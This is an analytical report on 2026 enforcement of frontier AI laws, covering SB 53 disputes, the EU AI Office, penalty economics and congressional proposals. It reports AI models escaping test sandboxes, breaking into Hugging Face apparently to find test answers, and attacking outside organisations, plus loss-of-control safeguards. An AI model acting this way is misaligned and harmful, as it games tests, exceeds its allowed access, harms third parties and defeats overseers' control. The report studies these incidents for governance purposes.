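The first public dispute over SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help someone cause significant harm through hacking.

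The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said that a "high" rating for cybersecurity required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, such as by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group could find no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release.

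OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

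Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. If he is right, the state could prove a violation from the text and the missing safeguards alone. Under OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to prove that the model could work independently for long periods. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

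OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a safeguard against a model acting on its own matters more if the model can do so for a long time. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI published its clarification together with the model that had reached the threshold. If a developer can decide what a promise means just when keeping it becomes inconvenient, the legal duty to keep it adds little. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should at least have clarified the rule before the release.

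Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He summarized the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirements. It committed the company to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI would assign the model to one of three tiers, each with its own safeguards.

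The Midas Project then looked for these tiers in OpenAI's safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and found none, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The group now alleges at least three violations of SB 53 in 2026.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the new models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest category. It said the newer framework explains how its existing practices meet particular legal requirements.

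This allegation is much easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can search a report for a tier. But a missing tier in a public report doesn't show that OpenAI never assigned one. SB 53 also requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework. OpenAI may therefore have breached the reporting duty if it assigned tiers internally, or the duty to follow its framework if it didn't. Its best defence is probably that the assessments under the older framework were the ones it had promised, only with different labels.

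That defence is fairly plausible for cyber risk, because OpenAI tested the models and published a rating. The missing tier may be little more than a paperwork failure. The defence is weaker for loss of control. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk, so OpenAI may have skipped some of the work as well as the label.

The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier, for a total of twelve violations. Even $12 million would be a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

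No regulator or court had found a violation of SB 53 in either dispute by early December 2026. The allegations show that outsiders can use a public framework to check a company, as supporters of the law had hoped. They also show that specific promises can expose a company to criticism, since OpenAI would have been safer from this criticism if it had never said it would assign tiers.

### The Hugging Face incident

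OpenAI had already lost control of some of its models before the Midas Project complained about the missing assessments of loss of control. In July 2026, it was testing internally how well the models could hack, with their usual safeguards turned off. The models got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

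Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Hugging Face later said that five customer datasets had been accessed.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. The break-in fell outside the reporting duty because it injured no one and caused no catastrophic harm. According to KQED, the law also expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face might still have traced the attack to it.

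Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Outsiders can't tell whether other frontier developers had no such incidents or had some and didn't disclose them, just as they can't tell why a New York employer has posted no bias audit.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was the first major developer to call for changes. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

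That definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in but not a model that took over part of its own developer's network. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around internal security controls. The company may sincerely have wanted a better law, but it also had practical reasons to ask. A rule for everyone would impose the same monitoring costs on its competitors, and whoever proposes a definition first has a good chance of shaping the final version.

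### California sues under older laws

Bonta had opened an investigation by early September. He already had some influence over OpenAI because he had helped approve its restructuring in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes a binding agreement from that time. The agreement required an internal OpenAI committee to review the safety and security of each model, among other security commitments. On 30 September, Bonta's office served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for information.

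On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how closely it watched them. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

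The state also describes other break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including one into a foreign government's health databases. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

If these figures are right, the public had heard of at most a third of the cases. Some of the others may have been trivial, such as an agent that reached a website it wasn't supposed to visit and did nothing there. The state says it can't tell whether they were, because OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It describes the company's answers to its subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer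 hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also puts this alleged obstruction at the centre of the case.

The suit rests on two California laws much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, and lets the state ask a court to stop the cause. The complaint's caption cites only these two laws, and its introduction doesn't mention SB 53. SB 53 could still come up, because the Unfair Competition Law generally lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice. The state accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 prohibits.

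Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. That is one four-hundredth of the maximum under SB 53, but the total depends on what counts as a violation, as it does with New York's fines for missing bias audits. If a court counted only the 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

If it counted every person who relied on a misleading statement, and a million Californians had done so, they would owe

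1,000,000 × $2,500 × 2 = $5 billion

A court is unlikely to go that far, but the range makes the fine hard to predict. The other demands could matter more. The state wants OpenAI to pay back money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants court orders forcing the company to change how it tests models.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had responded openly since the incident by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for spotting agents that act against instructions. OpenAI also said it would keep working with the Attorney General's office.

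The reply is partly persuasive, since Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents, but it doesn't address the claims that OpenAI misled the public or withheld information from investigators. No court has tested any of these claims yet.

For other developers, the suit raises the expected penalty more than anything that has happened under SB 53. Judged by SB 53 alone, the July incident carried no legal risk in California, because the law didn't even require a report. If developers react as the American paper mills did when their neighbours were fined, they will now take the risk of losing control of a model during testing more seriously.

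Developers may also learn to keep quiet about incidents that nobody else has noticed. OpenAI volunteered information about its models' escape, and four months later the state used the incident to sue it. The allegation that OpenAI disclosed too little gives developers a reason to disclose more, but only if they think the state would find out about the incidents they hide.

### The EU's year of dialogue

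In the year before the AI Office could punish anyone, it discussed with providers how to improve their practices. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these discussions "technical compliance dialogues". Providers of the most advanced models already had to notify the Commission about those models and assess and reduce the models' systemic risks.

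Most of the relevant providers signed a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral AI, but not Meta (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Signing has some practical value because the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send non-signatories more requests for information.

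The dialogues took place in private, so it is hard to know what they achieved. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, describes the supervision in that period as "very cooperative". The providers may have improved their testing a great deal, or they may mainly have prepared documents for the following August. The same uncertainty applies to South Korea's grace period.

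Since August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to test models with the help of independent experts and require providers to reduce risks. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which Christoph puts at more than €9 billion for Alphabet.

Having to withdraw a model could cost a provider more than the fine. Suppose a provider has a turnover of €10 billion and earns a fifth of it in the EU from one model. Its maximum fine is €300 million, but it would lose about €333 million in revenue if the model were unavailable there for two months. Chinese regulators can also block companies' income, and can often do so before a product launches. The Commission would have to withdraw a product that people and businesses already depend on, so it will probably save this power for serious cases. A provider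 that expects this has little reason to fear withdrawal over a late document.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it received its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models, which could help it learn about breaches that no public document reveals.

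The Commission's tone hardened after the summer's incidents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order", and mentioned that the Commission could withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

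In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by their AI systems, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on the 9th. In Anthropic's case, a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the incidents had affected any EU-based organisations.

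Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not accused either company of a breach.

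### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Both incidents happened while the companies were testing their models, and the AI Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiries as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Lawyers disagree about this, as Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also reports.

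The argument for exempting the incidents is that the Act doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the models escaped during a test. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested treating the incidents instead as a sign that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during their internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, because it requires providers of the riskiest models to assess dangers that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use.

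The exemption for work before release could apply differently to models in the same incident. KQED reports that the Hugging Face attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. If it offered that model in the EU, the exemption is less likely to cover GPT-5.6 than the unreleased model.

SB 53 had a similar gap. Both laws work best for models that the public can use, since legislators mostly pictured harm after release. If the Commission opens a case and the courts reject its reading of the Act, developers will learn that the Act doesn't cover their internal tests. The Commission may therefore prefer to settle. It can make a provider's promises to reduce a systemic risk legally binding and then close the case, much as in EU competition law.

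### Can a small office supervise the largest developers?

Christoph calls the AI Office "significantly underresourced". He says the unit that supervises the riskiest models is small and that few outside experts could evaluate such models for it. He cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office has some advantages over the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. It supervises only a few frontier developers, and it can fine them without first settling disputes with other countries' regulators.

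Christoph thinks the closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission also enforces directly. Its duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months. Christoph argues that the proceedings made platforms take the law more seriously, even though the Commission fined nobody in the first year. The first fine, €120 million for X, came in December 2025, about two years after the proceedings began. On that timetable, a fine over the summer's AI incidents would come around the end of 2028, when the models involved will probably be obsolete.

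Providers may still respond much earlier. Answering a request for information takes staff time and requires them to put their account of events in writing, and a formal investigation would attract publicity. But as with the compliance dialogues, the AI Office will probably need to impose a penalty at some point if providers are to keep taking its requests seriously.

### What model pages reveal about compliance

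Frontier developers are a small part of the AI industry. Hugging Face hosts millions of models, datasets and small applications, mostly from much less prominent publishers, whose public pages show how some have responded to the AI Act. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched about 4.2 million of these pages in September 2026, soon after the Commission's power to issue fines began.

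1,394 pages, or 0.033%, mentioned the Act in a relevant way. Two researchers independently sorted every mention by type, agreed in about 95% of cases and settled the rest together. The most common type by far was a short statement that the publisher complied, or that somebody else was responsible for complying.

| Type of page | Pages mentioning the Act | Pages with such a statement | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
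| Models | 1,012 | 955 | 94% |
| Datasets | 211 | 116 | 55% |
| Applications | 171 | 57 | 33% |
| Total | 1,394 | 1,128 | 81% |

A typical statement was a sentence or a paragraph long. Some publishers wrote that their licence ensured compliance with the Act, and others wrote that users in the EU were responsible for following it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that publishers wrote more about who was responsible for compliance than about how anyone had achieved it. Readers can't tell from these statements whether the publisher did anything else to comply.

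Many of these statements don't achieve even formal compliance. The Act requires a provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A statement that users are responsible meets neither requirement and doesn't transfer the provider's duties to them. But some publishers may have the required documents elsewhere, and others may have no duties under this part of the Act.

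For the same reason, the 0.033% is not a compliance rate. Many of the pages belong to hobbyists, or describe small models and datasets that the rules for general-purpose models don't cover. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from part of the documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The search also missed publishers who complied with the Act without naming it.

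Some publishers were unsure whether the Act applied to them. One claimed an exemption because its model had used fewer than 10^23 computational operations in training. That threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines and does not appear in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also looked at whether users police each other. They found 15 reports of alleged violations in the platform's discussion threads, but one person wrote ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three cases. Public complaints on this platform are therefore unlikely to save the AI Office much work.

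A few publishers changed what they offered. The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, said it was retiring them partly to prepare for the AI Act. It also wanted to simplify its range of models, so the law may only have sped up a decision it would have made anyway.

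## Which frontier safety duties are likely to be kept, and which reforms would help?

SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and the AI Office has had its full powers for only four months, so forecasts of how frontier developers will behave have to rely partly on evidence from other industries. Firms in those industries complied more when outsiders could see a breach, when complying was cheap, and when someone was willing to act on a breach. The table applies these tests to developers above SB 53's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, and its ratings are judgements.

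| Duty | Can outsiders see a breach? | Cost of complying | Who would act on a breach | Prediction for 2027 | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, at once | Low | California, AI Office, watchdog groups | Nearly all do it | High |
| Publish a report with each model | Yes if it is missing, less easily if it is thin | Low to moderate | California, AI Office, watchdog groups | Nearly all publish, but some reports lack promised content | Fairly high |
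| Run the promised tests | Rarely | Moderate, mostly in time | Employees, AI Office | Developers run most tests, but shorten or reinterpret some before urgent releases | Moderate |
| Report incidents | Only if a victim or employee speaks up | Low to file, possibly high in lawsuits and lost trust | Victims, employees, California | Developers report what others already know and underreport the rest | Moderate |
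| Secure model weights | Almost never before a theft | High | Investors, security agencies | Good protection against ordinary thieves, not against the strongest state hackers | Fairly high |
| Delay a release at a risk limit | Rarely, because the developer judges whether it has reached the limit | Very high | Governments, employees | Short delays, mostly under government pressure, and no long pause by one company alone | Moderate |

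The duties to publish safety frameworks and model reports resemble British pay gap reporting, since the documents take little work to produce and anyone can notice if they are missing. The leading American developers published frameworks before a law required them. The prediction that developers will publish model reports would be wrong if two or more large developers released a major model in 2027 without any report.

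Compliance with testing duties is harder to predict. Developers already run many tests because they need to know what a model can do before they sell it. But a test for dangerous abilities may bring only delay and expense, and few outsiders can tell whether it lasted three days or three weeks. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* points out that SB 53 has no independent audit requirement and no ban on releasing dangerous models. California would probably learn about a skipped test from an employee, if at all.

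Outsiders can't check which incidents developers have reported. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

Developers have their own reason to protect model weights, which are among their most valuable property. But that reason is limited to their own losses and doesn't include the harm a thief could do to other people with the model. SB 53 mainly requires a developer to explain in its framework how it secures unreleased weights, so a developer with weak security might comply by describing it honestly.

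### What a two-week delay costs

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about 17.5 hours of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, and 26 minutes for one with $20 billion.

The cost of a delay depends on what the new model would earn. Assume that it raises the developer's revenue by 20% from the day of release, until a competitor brings out an equally good model on a fixed date. Each day of delay is then a day of extra sales that the developer never gets back. Two weeks cost the smaller developer

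$100 million × 14/365 = $3.8 million

and the larger one $153 million. If only the fine matters, a developer will wait when the expected penalty exceeds the cost of the delay.

A $1 million fine is too small to deter either developer, even if the penalty is certain, because the delay costs more. If the chance of being fined is one in ten, the fine has to exceed $38 million for the smaller developer and $1.5 billion for the larger one.

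The next table shows how likely other fines would have to be. The compute percentages are the maximums that the Future of Privacy Forum reports for SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The table applies them to assumed training compute costs of $100 million for the smaller developer and $1 billion for the larger one. The daily fine comes from a bill that Ted Lieu's office announced, and the table applies it to all 14 days.

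| Fine for releasing two weeks too early | Probability needed, $500 million developer | Probability needed, $20 billion developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million (SB 53) | Never enough | Never enough |
| 10% of compute cost (SB 1047, first violation) | 38% | Never enough |
| 30% of compute cost (SB 1047, later violations) | 13% | 51% |
| 3% of turnover (EU AI Act) | 26% | 26% |
| $2 million a day (Lieu's bill) | 14% | Never enough |

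Only the turnover fine works equally well on both developers, because it grows with revenue, as the cost of delay does. If running the model uses up half the extra revenue, the costs of delay and the required probabilities all halve, but a $1 million fine is still too small.

The assumption about competitors matters more. If the model would sell for a full year regardless of its release date, a delay would only postpone the income. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a two-week delay would cost the smaller developer about $380,000, and a 38% chance of SB 53's maximum penalty would be enough to offset that. In this example, competition makes the delay ten times as expensive.

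Besides fines, developers risk a disaster that destroys the company. If the company is worth $10 billion, a one-in-1,000 chance of such a disaster has an expected cost of $10 million, which is enough reason for the smaller developer to wait. But if its managers put the chance at one in 10,000, the expected cost is $1 million and they release. Either way, they have no financial reason to count damage beyond what the company could pay.

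At least one developer delayed a major release in 2026. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.6 would start as a limited preview at the US government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the government had cleared a broad release.

No statute required OpenAI to wait. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws, says the June executive order made such reviews voluntary. But it reports that on 12 June the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models. OpenAI could reasonably have expected worse than a fine if it refused. Like the Chinese filing system, the case suggests that developers will accept delays when the government can stop them from selling.

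### How frontier developers differ from the firms in the studies

Most of the best evidence comes from factories, mills and websites. Frontier developers differ from these in several ways, some of which make compliance more likely and others less likely.

The small number of frontier AI companies probably improves compliance with the duties that outsiders can see. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. A regulator could examine every one closely each year, which is impossible with websites, and each company will hear about a penalty against another. But a regulator may hesitate to punish a company whose models the government itself uses, and five companies can easily shape what counts as normal practice.

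Frontier developers also get far more attention than a paper mill. Journalists and groups such as the Midas Project read their documents closely. This scrutiny helps with duties to publish frameworks and reports, but hardly helps with duties to test models and secure their weights. It may even worsen testing and security if staff spend their time on the documents that critics will read.

Racing mostly lowers compliance, because even a two-week delay can affect which company has the better product. This was seldom true of pulp mills, although they competed too. Racing also gives a company a reason to loosen its safety framework when it sees a competitor do so.

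Developers' dependence on investors and public trust both encourages and discourages compliance. A developer can lose customers, staff and funding after a scandal. But investors also want growth, and they can see a late release much more easily than a skipped test. So this dependence probably does more to support visible duties than burdensome ones that are hard to observe.

The last difference is how much harm a single breach could do. Regulators of air pollution can accept that some plants break the rules each month, provided the plants repair what went wrong. A compliance rate that would be excellent for a factory may be too low here. If five developers each release ten models a year, and each release has a 98% chance of meeting the safety rules, the chance of at least one breach in a year is

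1 − 0.98^50 = 64%

Most breaches would do no serious damage. But fining one developer deters others only if people survive the breach and learn from it, so fines after the fact are a poor tool against the worst cases. Developers who believe such cases could happen also have a strong motive of their own to be careful, which few polluters had.

### The case for light penalties

Supporters of SB 53 have a serious argument for starting gently. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to reduce the dilemma by making companies disclose what they know, so that later rules can be based on better evidence. One of the report's writers now works at Anthropic, another at the Californian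 office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers at OpenAI. These ties bring both inside knowledge and possible conflicts of interest.

The argument for weak penalties is strongest for testing. Anthropic found its own thresholds ambiguous, and a state that heavily fined developers for inadequate tests would be punishing them for failing to meet a standard nobody can yet define. The argument is much weaker for hiding an incident or lying about a test. Regulators already know that both are wrong, and they need accurate reports to learn from.

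Aviation offers the best-known example of getting more information by punishing less. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach, but United had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots did not trust the FAA, which could suspend their licences.

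A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days generally escapes the penalty, though the FAA can still record the violation. The protection excludes crimes, accidents and pilots with a recent violation. NASA removes names before it shares a report. Pilots and other aviation workers have filed well over a million reports, so they evidently trust the system. Its effect on safety is harder to measure because aircraft and training improved over the same decades.

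For AI developers, confidentiality might matter more than a waived fine. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $5 million in lost business and a $1 million fine if it became public. If the developer hides the incident and there is a 20% chance that it becomes public anyway, the expected cost is 0.2 × $6 million, or $1.2 million.

| Choice | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| Hide the incident | $1.2 million |
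| Report it publicly and pay the fine | $6 million |
| Report it publicly, with the fine waived | $5 million |
| Report it confidentially, with the fine waived and $500,000 in staff and legal costs | $500,000 |

To get a public report, the state would have to both waive the fine for reporting and raise the fine for hiding to more than $20 million. Light penalties for honest mistakes therefore work best alongside heavy ones for concealment. SB 53 provides confidentiality but, unlike NASA's system, doesn't separate the handling of reports from enforcement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Attorney General can pass incident reports to other agencies, and his office also brings the penalty cases. After California's suit against OpenAI, a developer may well worry about what it hands over.

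Confidentiality also has drawbacks. Watchdog groups could not use a secret report to pressure a developer, and Hugging Face's customers would still want to know that someone had accessed their data. A regulator could keep reports of near misses confidential but require public notice when outsiders suffer harm.

Another argument is that heavy regulation favours large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more revenue. The GDPR provides some evidence for this. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that after the law took effect, websites were more likely to drop small outside suppliers than large ones, so the market became more concentrated. A $2 million audit would cost 0.4% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $20 billion. Legislators usually respond with revenue thresholds. But the argument applies more to high fixed costs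 than to high fines. A flat $1 million penalty would take 40 times as large a share of the smaller company's revenue, while a fine set as a percentage of revenue would take the same share from both.

### Which reforms have the best support?

Widening the definition of reportable incidents looks like the easiest useful change. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary by Lori Trahan's office of the July version of a federal bill, counts unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control as critical incidents, apparently without requiring that anyone get hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified. But trivial reports could overwhelm regulators, since OpenAI reportedly lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. To prevent this, developers could report serious cases within days and send the rest in a monthly summary.

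Independent auditors could help with the duties that outsiders can't see, if developers don't choose the auditors. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord that includes independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as continuing a self-regulatory approach. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December. They will therefore hire their own auditors, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

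The Gujarat remedy, in which auditors are assigned centrally and paid from a common fund, would be affordable because there are so few developers. If five developers each had four major releases a year and each audit cost $2 million, the fund would need $40 million a year. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that at this scale the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry. The main obstacle to either plan is a shortage of qualified people.

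An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework will approve a bad framework. American food inspections had the same weakness. In September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and government-set safety standards. But CSIS reports that California and New York removed an audit duty from their bills, while Illinois kept one in SB 315.

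The power to stop a release most directly addresses the duty that developers are least likely to keep. If a developer needs approval first, as in China, it has a reason to supply its evidence quickly, and the regulator doesn't have to detect a breach. A rule that holds back every competitor for the same time also removes much of what a developer would lose to them by waiting, except to foreign companies that the rule doesn't cover. An emergency order has some of the same advantages, since defying it is hard to hide. Lieu's bill would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying such an order, more than the $11 million a day that the new model brings in for the larger developer in the example.

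However, a release power delays safe models as well as dangerous ones, and officials could use it to favour companies they like. Its effectiveness also depends on the agency's staff. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that such a gate is only as binding as the agency's capacity allows. An agency that can't judge a model may approve it because its paperwork is good, which could reward symbolic compliance.

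Larger penalties would help less by themselves. The GDPR's record suggests that regulators seldom impose fines near a high maximum, and a 3% fine deters the early release in the example only if the chance of being fined exceeds 26%. A fine based on compute cost also shrinks as training gets cheaper, even if the model is just as dangerous. Turnover is easier to verify than compute cost and better reflects what the developer stands to gain.

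Bigger fines could also get regulators better information by funding larger rewards for whistleblowers. A 20% reward on a fine of 3% of turnover would be $3 million even for a developer with a turnover of $500 million, compared with $200,000 on SB 53's maximum fine. SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, and employees who win a retaliation case can recover their legal fees, according to the National Law Review. Neither offers much to someone who expects never to work for a frontier developer again. Evidence from fraud reporting favours rewards, though they have not been tested directly in AI companies.

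### The proposals before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Power over releases | Other features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
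| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release | Licensing of advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block unsafe models | Liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

As drafted, the SAFE AI Act fits the evidence best. Its evaluators would work inside the company, where they could see whether staff ran the promised tests, and they would not depend on the developer for their pay. The draft covers internal use as well as public release, so it would address the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. Its liability rule would make developers pay for harm to outsiders, at least up to the value of their assets. The act would also include civil penalties and let states adopt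 stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office.

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to see things the company's way, so the government should probably rotate them, as Gujarat's rules required for auditors. Most of the measures would also take 18 months to start. By comparison, OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra in about seven months of 2026. Emergency orders, however, would be available almost at once.

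The MONITOR Act relies most on the power to stop a release. Who selects and pays its private verifiers would determine whether they are more independent than New York's bias auditors. The FRONTIER Act leaves developers the most freedom. That suits a period when nobody knows the best tests, but without binding standards, verifiers have less to judge a weak framework against. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticised the July version for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

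That version would have blocked new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws, so California could keep enforcing SB 53 alongside any of them. Congress has little time left to act on them, because unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 and would have to be reintroduced.
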